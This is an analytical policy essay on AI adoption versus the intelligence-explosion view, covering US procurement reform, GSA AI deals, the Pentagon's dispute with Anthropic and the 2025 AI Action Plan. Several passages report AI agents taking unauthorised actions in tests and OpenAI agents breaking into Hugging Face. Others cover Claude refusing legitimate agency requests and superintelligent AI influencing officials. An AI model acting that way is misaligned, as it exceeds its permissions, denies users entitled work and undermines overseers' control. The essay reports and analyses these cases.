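Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of progress as a loop between research and real-world use. Narayanan argues in his slides that models have learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing. If so, slow adoption also holds back the next generation of products. The argument is strong for fields like medicine or management, where an AI's decisions must be tested in the real world, but weak for mathematics, programming and AI research, where a model can check its own attempts.

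Even where people adopt AI quickly, the work around it can limit the gain. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe much office work as a sandwich of deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up the middle, but they expect the two outer layers to resist automation however capable the models become. Suppose writing code takes half of a software project's time. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% as long as before, and if AI makes coding instantaneous, the project takes 50% as long. The tenfold speedup therefore achieves most of the time that faster coding can save, and any large further saving has to come from the rest of the project, such as meetings, testing and work with the customer.

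Earlier software has often already sped up the easy parts of a job, which leaves the slow parts for AI. In some fields, the gains from faster work also cancel out. If the lawyers on both sides use AI to write twice as many motions, the court has more to read and neither client is better off.

### Multiplying capability by use

A simple calculation shows why the diffusion view attaches so much weight to the later stages. Suppose a country's benefit from AI equals the quality of its models multiplied by the share of suitable work in which people use them. A country whose models are 20% better than ordinary ones, but which uses them in only 30% of suitable work, gets 1.2 × 0.30 = 0.36 units of benefit. A country that uses ordinary models in 60% of suitable work gets 1.0 × 0.60 = 0.60 units, so the country with better models benefits 40% less.

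The first country could draw level by raising its use from 30% to 50% or by making its models twice as good as its rival's. Raising use may well be easier at the ordinary pace of progress. But in an intelligence explosion, making models that much better might take only months, so the calculation favours adoption only while the gap between models stays modest.

A study cited in Narayanan's slides found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours assisted gives a gain of about 25% per assisted hour. If that gain stayed the same and AI assisted 30% of hours, productivity would rise by 7.5%.

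The multiplication doesn't account for how much people change their work. Brookings distinguishes how many firms and workers adopt AI from how much it changes what they do, and argues that broad growth needs both. Suppose the first country's firms rebuild their work around AI and get twice as much from each use, while the second country's firms only add a chatbot to their old routines. The first country then has 0.72 units to the second's 0.60, and the ranking reverses. Factory owners likewise gained more from electricity when they reorganized their work around it.

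Quality and use also depend on each other. If an AI bookkeeper gets one invoice in a hundred wrong, somebody has to check every invoice. If it gets one in a hundred thousand wrong, the firm may stop checking, and the tool becomes worth having in many more places. A modest improvement in the model can therefore cause a large increase in use. Use also improves the model when users report faults that developers then fix.

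The calculation treats all uses of AI as equal, which suits a question about living standards better than one about national power. AI research employs a tiny share of a country's workers, but it is the use that could set off an intelligence explosion. An attacker breaking into a power grid needs one good model but doesn't need the rest of the country to adopt AI. For these uses, the quality of the best model matters much more than how widely AI is used across the economy.

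AI capability spreads between countries more easily than adoption does. A Brazilian firm can download a Chinese open-weight model in an afternoon, but it still has to learn how to use it within its organisation. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, most countries will have access to nearly the same models, and most of the differences in benefit will come from differences in use.

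### The case against racing for AGI

Two American defence scholars, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used this reasoning to advise Washington in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025. Their essay, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, argues against the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human cognition, including the ability to learn new things. According to that idea, the first country to build AGI would improve it so fast that it could shut everyone else out. Horowitz and Kahn reply that researchers don't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as winning. They expect a series of separate advances over a generation instead.

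Their historical example is the car. Nikolaus Otto built his engine in Germany in 1876, and engineers improved it for decades before cars became common. Ford, an American company, became the most prominent early leader of the car market through new ways of producing cars. Firms in many countries made fortunes from the engine, and Germany couldn't prevent this.

Some of this argument is weaker now. Horowitz and Kahn cited the modest reception of OpenAI's GPT-5, and weaknesses such as shallow reasoning, to support their doubts about AGI. A year later, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. The lack of an agreed definition of AGI is also less of a problem for the explosion view than they suggest, because an intelligence explosion could happen even if no one agreed on whether to call the result AGI.

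Horowitz and Kahn's argument about adoption holds up better because it doesn't require AI progress to stall. They collect estimates that over 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilot projects never reach production. The consulting firm Gartner expected companies to scrap 40% of their autonomous agent projects by 2027. These figures show that buying AI doesn't guarantee benefiting from it, though a failed pilot can also be a cheap way to learn. Horowitz and Kahn blame many failures on poor integration with existing systems or on a tool that doesn't fit the problem. Better models may help with integration, but they would hardly help when the tool doesn't fit the problem.

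They want the government to teach its own staff to use AI, modernise its data and spend billions on procurement, partly so that private firms can see how a large organisation adopts AI. They also want it to expand the National AI Research Resource, which gives universities access to computing they could not afford themselves.

Horowitz and Kahn object to the pursuit of AGI only where it takes money and attention away from adoption. They don't ask officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they concede that some policies serve both aims. Public funding for research and development, such as that in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, leads to better algorithms for present uses and also brings more advanced systems closer. New power stations serve both aims too, since a data centre can use the electricity to train a model or to serve customers. Someone who fears an intelligence explosion, though,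 would see harm as well as benefit in such policies, because they hasten advanced AI.

### What the adoption figures count

Horowitz and Kahn warn that the US could build the world's best models and still fall behind countries that use AI better. It is hard to tell whether this is happening, because "adoption" can mean anything from asking a chatbot one question to earning more profit.

The broadest American figure comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks surveys of people who use generative AI at work or in private. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) covers use on the job. The Census Bureau surveys businesses, and Fortune reported its latest result in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026)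 gives the share of companies, in the US and elsewhere, that see an effect on operating profit. China's State Council set its targets in its August 2025 guidelines for the AI Plus initiative, which aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government.

| Source | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab, May 2026 | 62% of people in the US | Any use of generative AI, at work or in private |
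| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | 53% of US employees | Use at work at least a few times a year |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | 16% of US employees | Use at work every day |
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | About 25% of US businesses | Use by the business |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 37% of companies | Any effect on operating profit |
| China's target for 2027 | Over 70% | Spread of AI devices and AI agents |
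| China's target for 2030 | Over 90% | Spread of AI devices and AI agents |

The share of Americans counted as using AI falls from 62% to 16% when the definition narrows from any use to daily use at work. Use also differs widely by industry. According to the Census figures, over 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, more than twice the share for all businesses. McKinsey's 37% hadn't risen since its previous survey. More companies may be using AI without yet having changed enough to profit from it, as the diffusion view predicts, though profit also depends on prices and competition.

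China's 70% is a goal, and it covers "intelligent terminals" such as phones, computers and cars with AI built in, as well as AI agents, so comparing it with the Census Bureau's 25% doesn't show that the US is far behind. The State Council gave no formula for the figure, and a person who replaces an old phone might count towards the target without changing how they work. The nearest American equivalent is probably the 62%, which was already close to China's goal for 2027. Factories would allow a better comparison, because a robot on a production line is less likely to go unused than the AI in a phone. Horowitz and Kahn think China may be ahead in adopting robots.

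Even the speed of adoption is in dispute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call such comparisons misleading because a computer was expensive and took effort to set up, whereas anyone online can try a chatbot. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but by their account it had only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day, even though these better models had been available from the start.

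### Whether advanced AI would spread itself

The most serious objection to the diffusion view is that AI can do the work of its own adoption, so history may be a poor guide to how fast it will spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that this disagreement is central to the debate about AI and jobs. One camp expects adoption to be nearly seamless once AI is good enough, while the other expects errors and the effort of managing change to slow companies down for years.

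*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI will be adopted quickly. It first addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that safety concerns slow adoption. They had looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it. The AI Futures Project considers these examples outdated and specific to the 2010s. To install a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions and retrain its doctors, whereas a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone.

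On this account, the boldest users set the pace of adoption. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which use by legal professionals jumped from 19% to 79% in a year. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, but "clinical decisions" is a much wider category that can include looking up a dose. The two surveys of doctors are consistent with doctors often consulting AI but seldom letting it make the decision.

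General AI may also need less integration than older software. The AI Futures Project expects people to fit AI into their work the way a lawyer works with a paralegal or a politician with an aide. If an AI system could do whatever a capable new employee can, it could read the firm's manuals, ask colleagues questions and learn the unwritten rules. Firms absorb new employees in weeks or months. In the 15-year example at the start, AI that did much of the reorganising and cut that stage from ten years to two would reduce the total to seven years, saving far more time than faster research could.

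The AI Futures Project also rejects the self-driving car as evidence that AI must learn slowly from the world. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the project attributes the two decades that the cars needed to how inefficiently current AI learns from data. More efficient AI would need fewer risky trials. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two decades were unavoidable, but a developer would still have to prove to regulators that the car is safe, and proving that serious accidents are rare takes a great many miles of driving, however quickly the car learned.

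Defenders of the diffusion view can reply that obstacles other than capability, such as poor reliability, keep many organisations from handing work over to AI. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* describes tests by Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in which the consistency of AI agents lagged well behind their average accuracy and in some respects didn't improve as models advanced. GPT-5.5 committed moderately or highly serious violations of safety rules, such as taking unauthorised actions, on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12%. At 6%, an agent doing 50 tasks a day would commit three violations a day. If newer models cut the rate to a hundredth of that, a company with 1,000 such agents would still have 30 violations a day, so it would want people or other software to check the agents.

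Agents can become more reliable as they become more capable, so this obstacle may fade. Whether firms give agents access depends more on trust. To reorganise a firm, an agent must be able to read its files, enter its systems and spend its money. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such broad access violates a basic rule of computer security, which is to give each user and program no more access than its task requires. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a careful company has reason to apply this rule strictly. Competition gives companies a reason to relax it, because a firm that gives its agents wide access may outperform one that makes them ask permission for every step.

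Liability may be the longest-lasting barrier to adoption. If an AI system recommends the wrong treatment, the patient can sue the doctor or the hospital but not the AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices as overlapping barriers to careless use. These apply however capable the AI is, and a hospital that would have to pay for a mistake will want a person to approve the decision. In principle, an insurer could cover the risk once it had enough data on errors, but that data takes time to collect, and each new model makes some of it out of date.

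These replies work best for hospitals, banks and other regulated employers. They work badly for the AI labs, the government and the military, the three groups that matter most in *AI 2027*. The labs know how to use AI, already rely on it for much of their own work and face little regulation of what they do internally. In a survey cited by the AI Futures Project, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, though signing a contract doesn't mean the military is using the AI in the field yet. The AI Futures Project also concedes that AI will face more barriers where it needs robots and rebuilt factories. But slow adoption by hospitals would not stop an intelligence explosion inside a lab.

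The two sides disagree most about what would happen after such an explosion. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to remove the remaining barriers itself, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since the best human persuaders are already far better than the average one. Past forecasts give the diffusion view some support here. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, but he has conceded that those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

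People can also lower the barriers without superintelligence. A legislature can decide who pays when an AI system makes a mistake, and an employer can decide which files an agent may read. If China settles such questions sooner, it could overtake the US in adoption even with slightly worse models, while American hospitals and banks would still have good legal reasons not to use the better AI available to them.

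## Procurement reform and workforce training

The federal government can change AI adoption most directly in its own offices, because it writes the purchasing rules and pays the staff who would use the tools. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". If he was right, simpler purchasing should help bring AI into daily use, though buying the tools is not enough on its own.

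### From an agency's need to daily use

Suppose a benefits office wants AI to summarise the files its caseworkers read before deciding claims. It needs money first, and agencies prepare their budgets more than a year before they spend them, so nobody has budgeted for a tool that came out last month. The office must then let suppliers compete, or order through a contract that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has already negotiated. A security official has to authorise the system, privacy officials have to agree to its use on claimants' records, and the caseworkers have to learn how it works. Finally, the office has to change its routine, because caseworkers will have more to read if they still go through the whole file after reading the summary.

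The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025 to replace Biden-era rules. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025, available from AGORA), covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), covers how they buy it. The table lists the memoranda's main changes alongside GSA's programmes.

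| Step | What the reforms change | What can still stall the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Large agencies must publish a plan for removing barriers to AI; GSA negotiates discounts | Usage bills that nobody budgeted for |
| Competition | Agencies describe the result they want and leave the method to suppliers | Negotiating terms on data, testing and switching suppliers |
| Security authorisation | GSA tells agencies to build on approvals that other agencies have given | An official must still authorise each system before use |
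| Data access | Agencies must share AI code and list their data; vendors may not train public models on agency data without consent | Privacy reviews and poorly kept records |
| Training | Staff can take annual government-wide courses | Each agency decides how much to offer |
| Redesigned work | A chief AI officer promotes adoption | Managers have to reorganise the work themselves |

M-25-22 applies to purchases that agencies opened to bids on or after 30 September 2025. An agency must assemble a team from fields such as law, privacy and cybersecurity, and test the products on offer as far as it can. After the purchase, it must be able to evaluate the tool regularly with data that the vendor has never seen. These precautions are sensible, but most of them add work, so M-25-22 will probably improve purchases more than it speeds them up. The library of standard contract clauses that OMB ordered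 should still save time for agencies that buy later.

The Federation of American Scientists had already found that agencies and vendors struggled to follow AI guidance on top of the general purchasing rules and were unsure, for example, when to assess a tool's risks. The new memoranda also depart less from earlier policy than their titles suggest. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that two executive orders from Trump's first term had already set out risk-based principles and required agencies to list their uses of AI.

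AI may reach an office fastest through software that M-25-22 doesn't cover. OMB exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. If an update adds a summary button to the benefits office's existing software, caseworkers could have the tool within a day, without a competition and perhaps without anyone testing it on claims.

### Errors in high-stakes decisions

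OMB has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the primary basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services such as housing and insurance. Agencies must assess the likely effects of each such system, test it, keep people in charge of it and give those affected a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply, and they must stop using systems they can't make safe. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* describes two exceptions. Small, short pilots can be exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations.

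The claims tool may count as high-impact even though the caseworker formally makes the decision. A caseworker with 15 minutes per claim may read only the summary, which would then be the primary basis for the decision. If the tool left out an important fact in 1% of 500,000 claims a year and caseworkers noticed 80% of these omissions, they would still decide 1,000 claims on incomplete information. Caseworkers may also check less carefully as they come to trust the tool, so a test before launch can underestimate the errors that get through a year later. Regularly comparing a random sample of summaries with the full files would catch this, but it would use some of the time the tool saves.

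### One-dollar deals and the bills that follow

GSA almost completely removed the first two obstacles, budget and competition, for a year. Under its OneGov programme, it negotiates with AI companies on behalf of the whole government. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year (Government Executive, 2025), and Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini (GSA, 2025). Agencies could pay these prices without waiting for the next budget. By May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders for AI through the programme.

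The low prices were temporary. GSA announced that from October 2026 agencies would pay OpenAI for what they use, at half the normal price, for 27 months with no minimum order. According to GSA's *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence"), Claude is available at 40% off until January 2029. In late November, Google, xAI and Perplexity were still charging less than a dollar per agency, but those offers end in early 2027.

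An agency with 10,000 employees paid OpenAI $1 for the first year. If each employee now uses $2 worth of tokens per working day at normal prices, the discounted bill is about $2.5 million a year. AI agents that work through long tasks use far more tokens than a chatbot, so the bill could rise quickly even if the price per token stays the same. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review usage regularly.

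Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thinks the cheap offers have already weakened the government's bargaining position. She argues in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) that the dependence comes mainly from habit, because staff build their projects and routines around one assistant and don't want to start again. Taking that assistant away can also push staff towards unapproved tools. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation hadn't approved.

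OMB's remedy is contracts that are easy to leave, with clear prices, data in a form another vendor can use, and a duty on the old vendor to pass on what it knows. These terms help more with technical dependence than with habit. Tillipman advised agencies to secure good terms and develop the ability to leave while the promotional prices lasted. An agency could prepare to leave by keeping its instructions and test cases outside any vendor's product and having some staff use a second model. This costs a little every year but makes a threat to leave believable. OpenAI's new deal has no minimum order, which also helps because an agency can move some of its work elsewhere without paying a penalty.

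GSA credits its AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, or about $400 for each of the 3.5 million federal employees who gained access. If GSA calculated the figure by comparing the promotional price with the normal one, it includes savings on licences that agencies would never have bought at full price.

### Access, use and benefit

The 3.5 million employees have access to at least one of the tools, but it is less clear how many use them. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over a million users in federal, state and local government combined. Even if all of them were federal, they would be less than a third of those with access. Some staff may use Gemini or Claude instead, and the million users include people who tried ChatGPT only once.

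In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the AI uses listed in 11 agencies' inventories had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The inventories count the kinds of work agencies were trying AI on, so a tool with three users counts as much as one with 300,000. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, which at least helps outsiders find the riskiest ones. Officials at most of the agencies GAO studied also said that existing federal rules, such as those on privacy, could hold adoption back. This supports part of Barbaccia's diagnosis, though faster procurement would not remove privacy rules, which apply to how agencies use data.

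Showing that AI helps requires comparing work done with and without it. *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, makes this comparison for 5,172 customer support agents. The agents' employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15% on average, and inexperienced agents gained most. Like support work, many government jobs involve large numbers of similar cases and results that are easy to count.

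Asking people how much time they save is much less reliable. In a 2025 experiment, METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI on a random subset of 246 tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably a poor guide to today's tools, but people may still misjudge their speed just as badly.

The British government ran into this problem when it tested Microsoft's Copilot. In one trial, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own separate trial and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Both results can be true, because saved time raises output only if staff have more work ready to do and someone reorganises the day around it.

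Most American agencies can't give a tool to everyone at once, so they could get better evidence cheaply by choosing at random which offices get it first and comparing processing times and error rates. GSA's first year of nearly free access would have been a good opportunity to do this.

### The Pentagon's faster route

Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system, so the Pentagon largely sets its own rules. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models, and it counted more than a million users within about two months. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with the goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of public release. He also set up a board that could waive requirements not set by law.

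A 30-day target is very short by the Pentagon's usual standards. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get clearance for top secret work. Once a company has that clearance, much of the vetting can carry over to its next model, but the new model may behave differently and needs new tests. The target therefore makes the most sense for office work, where an error is easy to correct. A month would leave little time to find out how a model fails at planning a military operation.

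Hegseth's strategy also required every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Pentagon staff and contractors were using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon was already discussing that condition with the company.

### The dispute over Anthropic's conditions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil that autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable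 enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. Hegseth replied that no vendor would have a veto over the Pentagon.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the designation would imply that Claude was dangerous, while compelling its supply would imply that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even ones unrelated to defence.

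The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the challenges went to different courts. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system or introduce unwanted functions into it. The other, from 2018, covers the same kind of interference by "any person", as well as manipulating a product to deny or disrupt its use. An American company in a contract dispute fits the second definition more easily.

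Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising its views on AI, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic can't see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also cited a 4 March email in which a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before.

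Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not punished it for its opinions.

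The judges drew opposite conclusions from some of the same events. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. After an Anthropic executive commented to a contractor about the military operation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

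Katsas's point about training is the stronger part of the Pentagon's case. A refusal that the developer has trained into a model can stop it in the middle of a mission, which a contract can't do. But this is true of any model trained to refuse some requests, so it is a better argument for testing them all than for excluding one company. The Pentagon could also have bought from someone else. Lin accepted that it was free to do so, and Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the appeals court. The courts therefore have to decide what a dissatisfied buyer may do beyond switching suppliers.

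On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

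Meanwhile, the government's position is inconsistent. The Pentagon said in September that the designation still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). Yet GSA sells Claude to federal agencies at a discount, and Lin's order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

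The purchasing rules hardly address the risk that an agency will lose access to an AI model for political reasons. Within days of Trump's order, the health and treasury departments and several other agencies had begun to remove Claude. A benefits office that had spent a year building its summaries around the model would have lost it, however well it worked. The precautions against dependence on one vendor also protect against this risk, since an agency that can switch models to get a better price can also switch when it is ordered to stop using one.

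If a company can lose all its government business for limiting how its models are used, some vendors will drop their limits and others may avoid defence work. The military and its vendors could reduce this risk by agreeing on conditions of use, and on who may grant exceptions, before the military comes to depend on a model. Anthropic offered exceptions, but according to the Pentagon, officials would have had to call the company in real time to request one, which would work poorly in a war. Congress could settle more of the question by writing rules on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, so that "lawful use" would exclude the worst uses whichever vendor supplied the model.

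### Training workers and tracking their jobs

M-25-21 calls on all federal employees to learn at least the basics of using AI responsibly, and encourages agencies to recruit and train specialists. For workers outside government, Trump ordered a plan in April 2025 to reach more than a million new apprentices a year. That August, the Labor Department told states that they could spend federal training money on AI literacy.

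Past training programmes have had mixed results. In a large experiment on the main federal programme of the 2010s, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned some jobseekers in 28 areas to get personal help from staff, and others to get that help plus access to money for training. Over 30 months, the second group earned no more than the first, perhaps because many in the first group found training elsewhere. Programmes that prepare people for particular jobs in one industry have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, by Lawrence Katz and three co-authors, reviews four randomised trials of such programmes and finds that earnings rose by more than a tenth. These programmes also screen applicants and work closely with employers.

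A general course in AI literacy has more in common with the first kind of programme. It is cheap and quick to offer, but employers can't learn much from a certificate about what someone can do. Apprentices learn on the job, so their training can change with the tools their employer uses. But an apprenticeship usually takes at least a year, and by then AI may have taken over some of the tasks it teaches. Teaching people a whole occupation, including how to check AI's work, is safer than teaching them to use one product.

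Training also achieves little if the work around it stays the same. Suppose a claim takes 40 days because it waits for medical records and then for a supervisor's signature. A caseworker who learns to read files in half the time saves an hour, but the claimant still waits 40 days. The office would do better to train everyone who handles the claim as a team and let them change the process, such as by using AI to request missing records on the first day. Managers should judge the training by how long claimants wait and how often decisions are wrong, since course completion rates can be high even if neither improves.

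Governments also need to know which jobs AI is changing so they can decide whom to retrain. In 2025, New York added a question to its mass layoff notices that asks whether automation was a cause, but employers have little reason to say yes, since that would attract bad publicity. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced that November would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. These reports would still miss jobs that employers never advertise because AI does the work. Payroll records that show hiring by occupation and age could reveal a drop in hiring earlier, though they can't alone show that AI caused it.

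## What the 2025 AI Action Plan takes from each view

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House strategy, includes chip-control enforcement, secure data centres, easier procurement and worker training. The Trump administration published it on 23 July 2025 to replace President Biden's executive order on AI. The administration's web page on the strategy, *AI Action Plan*, lists three executive orders from the same day, on exports of American AI, permits for data centres and "woke AI" in government.

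The plan only makes recommendations to federal agencies. Its main drafter, Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House's science office, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that it contains no "shalls". On launch day, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that agencies could carry it out over one to three years with their existing funding and legal powers. The plan therefore leaves out anything that needs a new law, such as a rule on who pays when an AI system harms a patient.

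The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, open-weight models, science, worker training and the use of AI by companies and government. The second, on infrastructure, covers permits, electricity, chip factories and the tradespeople who build data centres. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers exports, export controls, tests of frontier models and protection against engineered diseases. Ball spoke of more than 90 recommended actions, and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103.

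### Sorting the 103 actions

The table sorts ten actions from the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) by what each would directly change if an agency carried it out well. An action counts as lead preservation if it would keep American frontier AI ahead of rivals, keep rivals from obtaining it, or show officials what frontier models can do. It counts as adoption acceleration if it would help people use existing AI more widely or better. Some actions count as both, and some as neither.

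| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give federal staff access to frontier language models, with training, where their work would benefit | Adoption | Puts existing AI into daily use |
| Set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can quickly test AI tools and share the results | Adoption | Lets cautious industries try AI sooner |
| Explore location checks on advanced chips | Lead | Helps keep compute out of rival countries |
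| Control exports of components for chipmaking machines | Lead | Slows a rival's own chip production |
| Test frontier models for national security risks | Lead | Shows officials what the models can do |
| Collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Lead | Shows how large the American lead is |
| Speed up permits for data centres | Both | A data centre can train models or serve customers |
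| Write standards for high-security data centres | Both (borderline) | Keeps out foreign spies and lets agencies use AI on secret data |
| Export complete packages of American AI | Adoption (borderline) | Spreads use abroad; any benefit to the lead is indirect |
| Buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "ideological bias" | Neither | Concerns what models say |

The plan's own headings are an unreliable guide. It lists the collection of intelligence on foreign labs under "Enable AI Adoption", for example. Sorting all 103 actions by the rule gives these totals:

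| Pillar | Lead | Adoption | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 4 | 36 | 12 | 6 | 58 |
| Infrastructure | 1 | 3 | 19 | 6 | 29 |
| Diplomacy and security | 12 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 31 | 15 | 103 |

Adoption has more than twice as many actions as lead preservation. Some of the classifications are debatable, but moving ten actions from adoption to lead preservation would still leave adoption ahead, 30 to 27. The totals are a poor measure of importance, because an online portal for research data counts as much as a new export control. One action, keeping national security tests of AI up to date, is counted twice because the plan recommends it in identical words under two headings.

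### Whether it is a diffusion document

Many readers see the plan as a diffusion document, and its diagnosis supports that reading. It says that what holds AI back is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations, and attributes this to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards. The government's online summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, adds that economic growth comes from the uses of technology. Horowitz and Kahn noted that the plan also seems to avoid any explicit mention of AGI.

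They nonetheless saw in the plan an "innovation-centric race for technological dominance". The plan's introduction says that the US must win a race, as it won the space race, and that the benefits will go to whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", which includes customers and applications as well as models. Someone who holds the diffusion view could therefore want to win that race too. The comparison with the space race fits the explosion view better, because landing on the Moon first was a single achievement that a rival could not share.

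The plan's omission of AGI is also weak evidence of what its drafters believed. In June 2026 Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he had written both for the officials of 2025 and for the same officials in the near future, when they would take AGI more seriously. He hoped they would then reread the plan and understand it differently. For instance, the plan calls for the Pentagon to arrange with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. Ball said this was an oblique reference to the military commandeering the country's data centres in a crisis, though to most readers it would look like ordinary preparation for war.

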